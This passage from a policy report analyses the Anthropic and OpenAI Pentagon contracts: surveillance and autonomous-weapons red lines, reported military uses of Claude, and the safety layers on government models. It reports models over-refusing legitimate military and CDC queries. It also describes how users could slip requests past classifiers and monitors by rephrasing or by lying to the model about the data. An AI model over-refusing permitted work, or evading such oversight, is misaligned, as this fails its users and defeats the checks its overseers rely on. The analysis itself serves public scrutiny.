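| Americans' messages swept up in foreign collection | Apparently not covered for FISA material; otherwise unclear | Not covered | Collection probably not covered; later searches unclear |
| A search for one named suspect | Not covered | Not covered | Covered on a plain reading, but the opening phrase may exempt it |
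| Automated profiling from public posts | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered for continuing monitoring; unclear for a single profile |

**Location data bought from brokers.** A military command might buy a worldwide feed of phone locations to find foreign fighters. The February text may not cover this, because it restricts only "unconstrained monitoring" of "private information", and the government treats the data as publicly available. The March text covers the "procurement or use" of such data, but only for deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans. Laperruque applied the March text to the prayer app. If only 1% of the app's users were American, the military would have received the locations of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them.

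If an analyst then asks the model which phones travel between American mosques, it becomes much harder to call the tracking unintentional. The Pentagon could still argue that the analyst is only querying data it already has. OpenAI's best answer is the word "use" in the March text, which would have little purpose if the restriction ended once the Pentagon had bought the data. Anthropic's ban covers the analyst's request more clearly, and perhaps also the original feed, depending on how many Americans must be tracked for surveillance to count as "mass".

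**Americans' messages in foreign collection.** The NSA might ask a model to summarize the messages of a target abroad, including some from an American cousin. Anthropic reportedly accepted this kind of work under FISA. OpenAI's text also seems to allow it, because the agency does not intend to monitor the American, but the NSA would first need a separate agreement with OpenAI.

The answer is less clear if the agency asks the model to search everything the agency has collected and list Americans who criticize US policy. Anthropic would presumably object to that as mass surveillance, but its reported concession on FISA material may not have ruled it out. It is also unclear whether "bulk acquired data" in Anthropic's draft included data collected abroad under Executive Order 12333. Under OpenAI's text, the request looks deliberate, but it could again fall outside the government's narrow meaning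 of "surveillance".

A counterintelligence officer might ask for everything the Pentagon holds on one American engineer suspected of selling secrets. Anthropic's ban would not apply, because investigating one suspect is not mass surveillance and Amodei expressly supported counterintelligence. OpenAI's March text, read literally, would forbid the request because the officer is deliberately monitoring an American. The Pentagon would probably argue that the text's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", allow a legal investigation to continue.

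An agency could run thousands of searches on named people, each with its own justification, and nothing public indicates how many would amount to mass surveillance under Anthropic's wording. The FBI has searched for Americans millions of times in databases containing Section 702 material. The surveillance court found "persistent and widespread" violations of the rules for these searches, including searches for protesters and political donors.

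**Profiling from public posts.** Anthropic's ban would probably apply if officials preparing to send troops to an American city asked a model to read residents' public posts and score how likely each person is to resist. People generally have little Fourth Amendment protection for what they post publicly. Pirate Wires quoted Amodei as concerned that publicly available data could yield a picture of the "attitude and loyalties of many or most citizens". SecurityWeek reported Michael's complaint that Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to "bulk-collect public information on people".

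OpenAI's February text probably permits the scoring because the posts are not private. Under the March text, following the residents' accounts for weeks would look like "monitoring", but scoring them once might not. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, told The Intercept that he doubted the Pentagon would consider building dossiers with a language model "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. OpenAI also has a red line against "social credit" systems, but its contract restricts such decisions only where existing rules require a human to approve them.

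### The separate agreement for the NSA

OpenAI said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before using its services. Laperruque called the exclusion meaningful because these agencies have the broadest surveillance powers and make significant use of purchased data. The exclusion would cover the Defense Intelligence Agency, one of the known buyers of phone location data, but not Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app data, because it is a combatant command rather than an intelligence agency.

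An intelligence agency might also use the model indirectly. Laperruque asked whether its staff could use the model in a joint task force, or have another part of the Pentagon run a request for them. OpenAI has not published contract language that answers this. Carson doubted that the contract contained the exclusion at all, since it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. OpenAI also did not present the exclusion as permanent. Mulligan wrote that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

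### What civil liberties groups concluded

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called terms such as "intentionally", "deliberate" and "unconstrained" "weasel words". It objected to the first two mainly because they do not restrict incidental collection. The EFF is right about that, but its criticism is less convincing for purchased data, which the March text expressly mentions. Laperruque, who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology but was writing in a personal capacity, gave OpenAI some credit for adding that language. He wanted the company to explain whether the addition covered analysis as well as collection, and what would happen when the government relied on a secret legal opinion.

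EFF did not want the public to rely mainly on Anthropic's stricter contract for protection either, because it believed that neither chief executives nor Pentagon officials should decide how much privacy people have. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

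In Just Security, the Brennan Center author proposed judging surveillance by its result, the collection and analysis of vast quantities of Americans' information, regardless of how the government obtained it. Both the purchases and the foreign programs would count under that definition. The author wanted Congress to make agencies disclose how their models affect Americans and prove that limits on keeping and searching data still work when a model analyzes the data.

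## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what does not

"Mass surveillance" has no legal definition, but the Pentagon has an official one for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, applies the term to any weapon that, once switched on, can choose targets and use force against them "without further intervention by an operator". The definition depends on who picks the target, so a missile isn't autonomous if a person chose what it would hit, however sophisticated its guidance software is.

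The AI companies use different wording. In his February 2026 statement, Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". Judge Lin described Anthropic's contractual ban as one on lethal autonomous warfare, and OpenAI's red line is the use of its technology to "direct" autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the term has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the narrower categories within it.

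### Who selects the target

A fully autonomous drone sent to destroy enemy tanks would search an area, decide which objects are tanks and attack them, with no further input from whoever launched it.

An operator-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets without waiting for permission, while a person watches and can stop it. The directive counts it as autonomous because it does not need that permission. Anthropic's ban may not cover it, because a person who can stop the weapon is not "out of the loop entirely", even with only seconds to act. The Pentagon could therefore argue that a supervised weapon is only partly autonomous.

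The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can choose one tank or a particular formation of tanks, and the weapon can then track the target, time its shots and steer itself to the target. It can also find possible targets and rank them for the operator. But "any tank of this model" is too broad to count as the operator's selection, so a weapon with that instruction would be autonomous.

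In decision support, a model analyzes information or proposes an action and a person decides what to do. For example, a model might read thousands of intelligence reports and list buildings that enemy commanders seem to be using. The directive doesn't define decision support, but it excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which appears to leave out most planning software.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's ban |
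|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapon | Activates it | Covered, usually with senior review | Covered |
| Operator-supervised weapon | Activates it, watches and can stop it | Covered, with no senior review for some defensive uses | Unclear |
| Partly autonomous weapon | Selects the target or a specific group of targets | Covered, without senior review | Not covered |
| Decision support | Reads the model's analysis or proposal and decides | Apparently not covered unless it is part of a weapon system | Not covered |

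### What the directive requires

Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon last revised it, in January 2023, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

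The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the human judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person does not have to control the weapon by hand or approve each shot. A 2018 government white paper called "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right level of judgment varies between weapons and situations. A commander who sent a well-tested autonomous drone into an area containing only enemy armor could therefore comply without seeing any of its targets in advance.

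The directive's more specific requirements are mainly about engineering. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions off.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. One of the officials who must approve development is the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden attacks are exempt from this review if they fire at equipment and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review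 for an urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber operations, so it does not apply to an AI agent that chooses and attacks computer networks on its own.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. The projects it surveyed included weapons for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage. Officials said such projects did not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely. This matters to developers such as OpenAI that rely on Pentagon policy to limit how their models are used, though it is not evidence that anyone has fielded an illegal weapon.

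### Whether the Pentagon revised the directive in 2026

President Trump's June 5 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it also calls for fielded systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable" and for clear lines of accountability. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted the approaching deadline that week, but no revised directive had become public by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest one publicly available.

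Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. He feared that a rushed update would weaken testing and human judgment. He also feared that adversaries might trick hastily fielded weapons into hitting American troops or civilians in an allied country, which could cost the United States its bases there. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations" from decision support systems, which the directive may not cover.

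An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise a directive without Congress's approval. Approval is indeed not required, but a 2023 law requires the secretary to tell the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. A later law also requires notice of waivers. Congress should therefore learn of a revision even if the public does not, though it would have to pass a law to reverse it.

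### Anthropic's reliability argument and the Pentagon's reply

Amodei objected to powering fully autonomous weapons with today's frontier models, not to autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine are vital to defending democracy, and that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defense. But he argued that the models are not yet reliable enough, so supplying them for fully autonomous weapons would endanger American troops and civilians. He added that the weapons would need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist, because models cannot be relied on to exercise the judgment that trained soldiers do.

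In a CBS interview quoted in the newsletter Natural 20, he gave friendly fire and the shooting of a civilian as examples of what could go wrong. But his February statement did not include test results, an acceptable error rate or a way to decide when a model was good enough. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted.

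This makes the weapons ban weaker in principle than the surveillance ban. Amodei considers mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and a more accurate model would only make it more effective. Better models would remove most of his case against autonomous weapons, though the question of oversight would remain.

According to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, the Pentagon assured Amodei that it did not want to use Claude for autonomous weapons, but the two sides could not agree on wording that would hold if the Pentagon changed its mind. Michael also argued that the military could come to depend on a company's model and then find, in an urgent situation, that the company's rules prevented the military from using it.

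Michael's worry is reasonable for a buyer. It also means the Pentagon, whatever its plans at the time, wanted to keep the option of lethal autonomy, which Anthropic wanted to exclude. The Pentagon could add that its own testing would catch an unreliable model before it reached a weapon. Anthropic knows more about how its models fail and the Pentagon knows more about the weapon and the battlefield, so they would have had to share what they knew to settle whether a particular system was safe. Anthropic's research offer would have involved roughly this kind of sharing.

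### Whether a model in the cloud can direct a weapon

OpenAI accepted the all-lawful-uses term but argued that deploying its models only in the cloud would keep them out of fully autonomous weapons. It wrote that powering such weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning the model would have to run on a device in the field, such as a drone.

OpenAI is right about some weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that most drones depend on a constant link to an operator. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most of them crash or drift off course. A drone that has to keep searching for targets after it loses contact needs its software on board, because it can't reach a model in a distant data center. These conditions give militaries some of their strongest reasons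 to want autonomy.

However, a weapon with a working link can take its targets from anywhere. In one possible arrangement:

1. A surveillance drone streams video of a road to a classified data center.
2. A model there identifies a truck as a missile launcher.
3. The model selects an armed drone nearby and sends it the truck's position.
4. The armed drone flies to the truck and destroys it.

Nobody approved the truck as a target, and the model ran only in the cloud. A delay of a second or two would make the model poorly suited to steering the drone on its final approach, but ordinary guidance software on the drone could do that. The directive's definition does not mention where the software runs, so the whole arrangement would be an autonomous weapon system.

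The same is true of crewed operations today. Bondar and Mande say a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack. The commander needs a video feed and a radio link, but no computer on the drone. A remote model with the same feed could make that decision if the military connected it to the weapon and let it act.

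Bondar and Mande similarly argue that the software that selects targets and commands the drones should count as an autonomous weapon in its own right, even though officials still tend to apply the label to the drone or munition. They want the United States to develop such weapons faster. Their criticism also points to a way around the rules, since officials who treat only the drone as the weapon might treat the model that picks its targets as planning software.

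Cloud-only deployment rules out weapons that must run the model on board, but not weapons that receive commands over a network. OpenAI's contract may not cover those networked weapons either, because its ban applies only where law or policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, which does not always mean control.

### Claude in the Maduro operation

The ban on autonomous weapons does not affect most military uses of a model. Amodei told CBS that Anthropic supported 98% to 99% of the military's use cases, according to Fortune (2026).

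In January 2026, US special operations forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro and his wife, who faced drug charges in the United States. Reuters' *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. The Journal cited people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fox News that the company could not comment on whether any AI model was used in a specific operation.

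Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) summarizes the same report and adds that the mission reportedly included "AI-enabled targeting" that helped bomb several sites in Caracas. It is not publicly known whether Claude did any of that targeting or only more routine work, such as summarizing documents. Maven and similar software combine many AI tools, most of which are not language models.

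Small Wars Journal described the reported use as conflicting with Anthropic's guidelines, which prohibit facilitating violence and developing weapons. But those were the public guidelines, and by January the Pentagon had looser ones. Even if Claude did suggest sites to bomb, there is no evidence that it could launch an attack without a person deciding to, so the ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied.

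*The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites an Axios report that Anthropic contacted Palantir after the operation to raise concerns about it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". These accounts could both be true if someone at Anthropic asked a question that Palantir or the Pentagon took as an objection. The Pentagon later used the episode against Anthropic.

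### Maven in the Iran war

Anthropic's Claude was still part of the Maven Smart System when the United States began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using the model. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, an established Pentagon acquisition program. Bondar and Mande describe Maven as software built for intelligence and targeting, not for directing thousands of drones in real time, which would make it decision support.

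In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, said the Pentagon had used "a lot" of AI decision support in planning strikes on Iran. He said planners used to have software propose a way to hit a particular target, but now they also ask it which targets are worth hitting and which weapons to use.

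Claude's role is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used it for "target identification", but the report relied on unnamed sources, and the command declined to comment on specific systems. The Next Web (2026) cites the command's figure of 13,000 targets in five weeks. It is unknown how many of these an AI system proposed, how many involved Claude, or how often people rejected a proposal.

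"Target identification" could mean that Claude translated an intercepted message that mentioned an address, or that it ranked a list of buildings to bomb. Neither use would count as a fully autonomous weapon under Amodei's definition if an officer made the final choice.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed nearly 160 people, mostly children, according to News Times' *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's red lines* (2026). The article reports that the military targeted the school based on outdated data in Palantir's software, which included Claude.

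Even if the report about the data is right, it doesn't show that Claude caused the mistake. An outdated database entry can mislead a planner who uses no AI. Claude might have repeated the error, missed evidence that the building was a school, or had no role in choosing this target. Each possibility would require a different remedy, and public information doesn't show which one occurred.

When Bloomberg asked about the strike in a June interview, Amodei called it "a really terrible thing to happen". He said Anthropic had no access and did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but that this use "doesn't even violate our red lines". He said that a human had made the final decision, and that military decision makers make terrible mistakes even at the best of times.

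The Next Web objected that he could not know whether the military had obeyed the principle of human decision-making without knowing how it had used the model. This is a fair criticism of his confidence that a human decided. His point about the red line is easier to defend, because it depends only on whether a person approved the strike, however much Claude contributed. Even so, he was relying on the military's account or its usual procedure, not on anything Anthropic had seen.

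The case also shows a gap in Amodei's reliability argument. He would not let a model choose whom to kill, because it might choose wrongly, but the same model can make the same mistake in decision support, where the only added protection is the person who reads its proposal.

### Approval at speed

That protection does little if the person approves almost everything the software suggests. The Next Web raised the concern that AI might produce targets so quickly that human review becomes "perfunctory", and said Central Command's figures supported it. Those figures, 13,000 targets in five weeks, work out to about 370 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock.

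But the total can't show how carefully people reviewed the targets. If 100 officers shared the work equally, each would have had fewer than four targets a day. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war. Better evidence would be the time spent on each target, the share of proposals that reviewers rejected, and whether they checked the original intelligence or only the model's summary of it.

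Clark pointed out that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise work on a strike, and their disagreements act as checks. A model may take the same considerations into account, but he called it a "black box" whose reasoning is almost impossible to follow. Even with extra time, an officer reviewing its proposal may be able to dispute only the conclusion.

Defenders of these systems can reply that a person is still legally responsible. Under Directive 3000.09, anyone who authorizes or operates a covered weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Human planners also miss things when tired or overwhelmed by reports, and a model that reads every report might find evidence that a building is a school. A person can also exercise judgment earlier, by limiting the area and types of target that the software may consider. This reply is strongest where someone has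 compared the performance of planners using the software with that of planners working alone, but the Pentagon has not published such a comparison for the Iran war.

Other governments want more specific rules. At talks in Geneva that ended in March, several states pressed for binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Even with that wording, states could disagree about how much time and information a person needs.

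Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published red line sets a minimum for human review. An officer who approves each target after two seconds is still in the loop, so a weapon that strikes only approved targets is not fully autonomous. To prevent perfunctory approval, a developer would have to write a different restriction, perhaps requiring reviewers to see the underlying evidence, and would need some way to check that they did.

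Congress may address the gap before developers do. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including target development. Clark called this a "big change". The bill would require the Pentagon to write its own guidelines for these systems. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such systems need legislative oversight, but worried that controls might not loosen quickly enough as the technology improves.

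## Technical safeguards and what the developer can see

A developer would have to see how officers and analysts use its model to know whether the officers review the model's proposals and the analysts follow a ban on mass surveillance. Anthropic cannot see this on the Pentagon's systems. OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. The difference depends on which safeguards go with the model onto a classified network and who operates them there.

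### What is left of Claude's three layers

In her August 2026 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training, real-time detection and the usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of this protection.

Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, a process AI companies call alignment. In this training, Claude also learns to refuse some requests. These refusals are part of the model, so they remain when it runs on a network with no connection to Anthropic. Anthropic makes Claude Gov refuse less, but Lin did not describe how its training differs.

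On commercial Claude, safeguards monitor use in real time and can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a "limited monitoring safeguard", which records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the safeguard cannot block a request or affect the model's behavior.

Claude Gov also has a usage policy, with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. But Lin found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

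Training is the only one of the three layers that can stop Claude Gov from answering a request, and Anthropic has loosened that training for these customers. If an analyst asked the model to work out the home addresses of everyone who attended a protest, the monitoring software might give the prompt a high score, but Claude would still answer unless its training led it to refuse. The score would stay on the government's side, and Lin did not say who can read it. It could help an internal investigator find the request later, but only if the agency or its contractor reviews the scores.

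### The dispute over a back door

The Pentagon initially claimed that Anthropic had far more control than this. In the March 2 memo that justified the supply chain risk designation, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also warned of hidden back doors and "drift", in which the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Government lawyers repeated the sabotage claim later that month, in a filing covered by the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

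Anthropic responded with a sworn declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, who said that a deployed Claude model cannot change on its own. He said Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. To change anything, the company must supply a new model, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told the appeals court in Washington the same thing in April and denied having any kind of "kill switch".

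Lin treated these facts as undisputed because the government offered no evidence against them. That is weaker evidence than an independent inspection. But the Pentagon had a strong motive to contradict Ramasamy and was in a good position to do so, since Claude was running on the Pentagon's own systems, which it had begun auditing for malicious software. Instead, its lawyers stopped relying on the claim of back-door access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They also used Ramasamy's description of the Pentagon's testing in their own argument.

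Evidence about a running copy of Claude does not show what Anthropic could put into the next version. Lin acknowledged that many technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. She answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, and that the government had not shown its tests would miss a problem. Tests can cover only a sample of what users might ask, so the worry about future versions is harder to dismiss. It remained part of the dispute over the designations, one of which the appeals court upheld in September, according to a Reuters report in Defense News.

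In defending itself, Anthropic showed that it could not sabotage Claude, but the same evidence showed that it could not enforce its two restrictions.

The company receives feedback from the Pentagon's testing and from customers. Ramasamy said that, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, government customers had only ever given positive feedback on Claude's performance. This is good evidence that the model was useful, but not that users obeyed the policy, because an official who got a forbidden answer would be just as satisfied with it.

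### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

Government users are much more likely to complain when a model refuses. In 2025, for example, commercial Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The court order does not describe the prompts, but the CDC has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and AI companies try to keep some of that information from the public.

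The developer of a commercial model usually cannot verify who is using it. An epidemiologist and someone planning a biological attack might type the same question about how a disease spreads, so the developer has to choose one level of caution for both. With Claude Gov, Anthropic knows the customers are government agencies and can train the model to answer more of their questions. Each agency then has to make sure its staff have a proper reason to ask.

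In an email sent during the contract talks, in December 2025 or later, Anthropic described the CDC's problem as "almost resolved". Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Lin found no sign that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or carelessly, or that it was unhappy with Anthropic's fix.

The episode also shows why a developer that cannot see prompts and relies on its customers' complaints will mostly hear that its model refuses too much. The CDC's staff could see that Claude had refused, and Anthropic learned of it. If Claude had instead answered a question it should have refused, the person who asked would have had no reason to report it.

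### How often models refuse military questions

There are no published refusal rates for Claude Gov. Two 2026 studies of other models produced such different results that a single refusal rate means little unless the test questions are also known.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans, one of whom had 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans wrote questions that soldiers would commonly ask but that a model was likely to refuse. Software searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and another AI model then sorted the responses containing such phrases into refusals, evasive answers and cases where the tested model lacked the information. Blank responses went into a separate category.

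| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2%. DeepSeek R1 answered two-thirds of the time, more often than any other public model.

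FitzGerald and colleagues thought the blank responses probably came from filters around the model. If so, the filters withheld 12.8% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's answers, while the model itself refused or evaded 40% of the questions. Training would then have blocked about three times as many questions as the filters, although the model might also have refused some of the questions that the filters caught.

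These figures do not measure how often a model would refuse a soldier's ordinary requests, because the veterans chose questions likely to be refused. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if commercial ones look unsuitable. However, one of the company's own models, adapted from an OpenAI model for military use, refused 96.7% of the same questions. Adding military knowledge evidently does not remove the refusals a model has already learned.

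*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 AI models on 519 multiple-choice questions and found almost no refusals. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, or nine questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some of the refusals. The questions are based on the Pentagon's law of war manual, training material on rules of engagement, and the military's ethics regulation. One, for example, asks what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. AI models drafted the questions, and people checked them against the source texts and reviewed them to avoid violent content.

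Choosing the right rule from a list is a much safer task than the ones the veterans had in mind, which probably explains most of the gap. The ranking of models also changed. DeepSeek R1 was the most willing to answer the veterans' questions but had the second-highest refusal rate on the multiple-choice test.

Johns and colleagues also tested the models' knowledge of the rules, which a refusal rate does not measure. Average accuracy ranged from about 81% to 95%. The models were less accurate when a task required weighing competing values or judging whether an attack was proportionate. A model with these weaknesses might refuse a lawful request and help with an unlawful one.

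### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI says it took a different approach from Anthropic's. In its February 28 announcement, OpenAI said it would not give the Pentagon models without guardrails or safety training. It said it would run a safety stack around the model and keep "full discretion" over that stack. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that read a model's inputs or outputs and estimate whether they belong to a forbidden category. A developer can set a classifier to block the request, alert a person or, like the one on Claude Gov, only record a score.

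OpenAI also said it would keep updating the classifiers, which a company can do without retraining the model. If users discover that rephrasing a surveillance request gets it past a classifier, OpenAI could train that classifier on the new wording. Someone still has to bring the update onto a classified network, which is one reason to have staff with security clearances.

If GPT 5.2 behaved on a Secret network as it did in FitzGerald and colleagues' tests, it would refuse nearly all of the veterans' questions. The Pentagon probably did not want that, since it sought "minimal refusal rates" in the early draft that Biddle obtained. OpenAI's public promise to keep safety training would still allow a model that refuses much less than the commercial version. In practice, such a model might not be very different from Claude Gov.

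Some of what OpenAI described was also still only planned. Within a week of the announcement, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy work, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that the two sides had set aside three months to settle matters including the technical safety mechanisms. OpenAI had already said it was "confident" that its safeguards, together with the contract and existing law, would prevent mass surveillance, but it could not have tested this on a system whose safeguards it was still negotiating.

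The Pentagon's acceptance of the arrangement is surprising, given what it said about Anthropic. A company that can update its classifiers at will can make a model stop answering requests it answered the day before. This is close to what Michael's memo called an unacceptable risk, and Anthropic did not even have that ability. In the newsletter article *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, thezvi argued that the contract terms hardly matter and that the deal rests on trust. On this view, the Pentagon trusts OpenAI not to start triggering its safety mechanisms without warning, and OpenAI trusts the Pentagon not to do anything too illegal. That may be right, but OpenAI's control may also be narrower than "full discretion" suggests.

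### What a classifier would have to know

Suppose an official gives the model a table of phone identifiers, times and places, and asks which phones were present at all three listed meetings. The official could be lawfully searching for foreign fighters or tracking American protesters. Map coordinates in Ohio would give a classifier strong evidence of the second use, but the two requests would look identical if the table identified places only by code number.

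Even the coordinates would not show the classifier whether a court had approved the search, whether the agency had bought the data or what the official planned to do with the answer. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei wrote that a model lacks information about whether its data comes from Americans, whether people consented to the data's use and whether a human is in the loop. He added that users can often defeat a model's safeguards simply by lying to it about the data.

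The software around the model could supply some of this information. An agency's system might label each dataset with its source and the legal authority that covers it, and the classifier could block any request without the right label. The system could also withhold target coordinates from a weapon until an officer had signed for them. But the agency would write the labels, so these safeguards would catch careless users more reliably than an agency determined to get around the rules.

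Mass surveillance is hard to recognize from a single prompt, because a lookup that is routine for one person may be what the developer wants to forbid when it is repeated for 100,000 people. To detect this, the safety stack would have to keep records and check them for patterns across users and over time. An OpenAI researcher, defending the deal in a personal capacity, argued that the scale of mass surveillance makes it easier to prevent, because the government would have to get around the safeguards repeatedly without being noticed. A critic replied that the government might not need to get around them, since each request could pass for ordinary data analysis. The researcher agreed that preventing such uses would require different methods from those used for biological and cyber risks, but thought the general process of testing and improving safeguards would still work.

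The critic's objection seems stronger for now because OpenAI has published no test results. The company could run a useful test without secret data by mixing simulated surveillance tasks with legitimate ones and counting how many of each the classifier blocks.

The all-lawful-uses term makes the problem worse. OpenAI's red lines prohibit some uses that may be legal, so a classifier that enforces them would have to block some lawful requests. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, asked whether OpenAI's safeguards would block such requests on purpose. It saw no other way for the company to enforce its red lines, and found it strange that OpenAI had not published the part of the contract that allows this blocking. It also asked what the Pentagon could do if it thought the safeguards made the model worse at lawful work. If OpenAI must then adjust them, its deal is much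 closer to Google's than it appears.

### Who reads the alerts

If a classifier flags requests without automatically blocking them, someone has to read its alerts, and there may be a great many. If 100 of a million requests were abusive, a classifier that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate ones would produce about 10,000 alerts, more than 99% of them false. Reviewers would have to investigate each alert, often without knowing the legal background, or raise the threshold and miss more of the abuse.

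OpenAI has not said who does this work. It promised that engineers with security clearances would help the government use the models, and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". That could mean the researchers approve sensitive requests, read alerts afterward or only hear about problems in general terms. OpenAI also said they would "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like periodic work than approval of individual requests. The contract's "System Oversight" section might clarify this, but it is blacked out. The legal expert consulted for the Astral Codex Ten post was very skeptical that the Pentagon would give OpenAI's staff a meaningful role in sensitive work.

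Access to classified material requires both a clearance and a need to see the material for a particular job, and the agency usually decides who has that need. An engineer who sees a worrying request may be unable to describe it to colleagues without clearances, possibly including the executives who would have to decide whether to end the contract. The engineer could still report it to an inspector general or to the Pentagon's lawyers, but that would leave the decision with the government.

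OpenAI might also be able to cut off the service. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* points out that systems running in the cloud are easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong. The public does not know whether OpenAI could do this itself or would have to ask the cloud host or the Pentagon.

### "Safety theater"

Amodei's memo, reportedly sent on February 27, was mainly an attack on OpenAI's deal. He estimated that safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. According to The Decoder, he also wrote that Palantir had offered both companies a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. He believed Palantir thought Anthropic only needed something to calm unhappy employees or hide from them what was happening. The memo leaked on March 4, and even some people who had sympathized with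 Anthropic criticized it. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei apologized.

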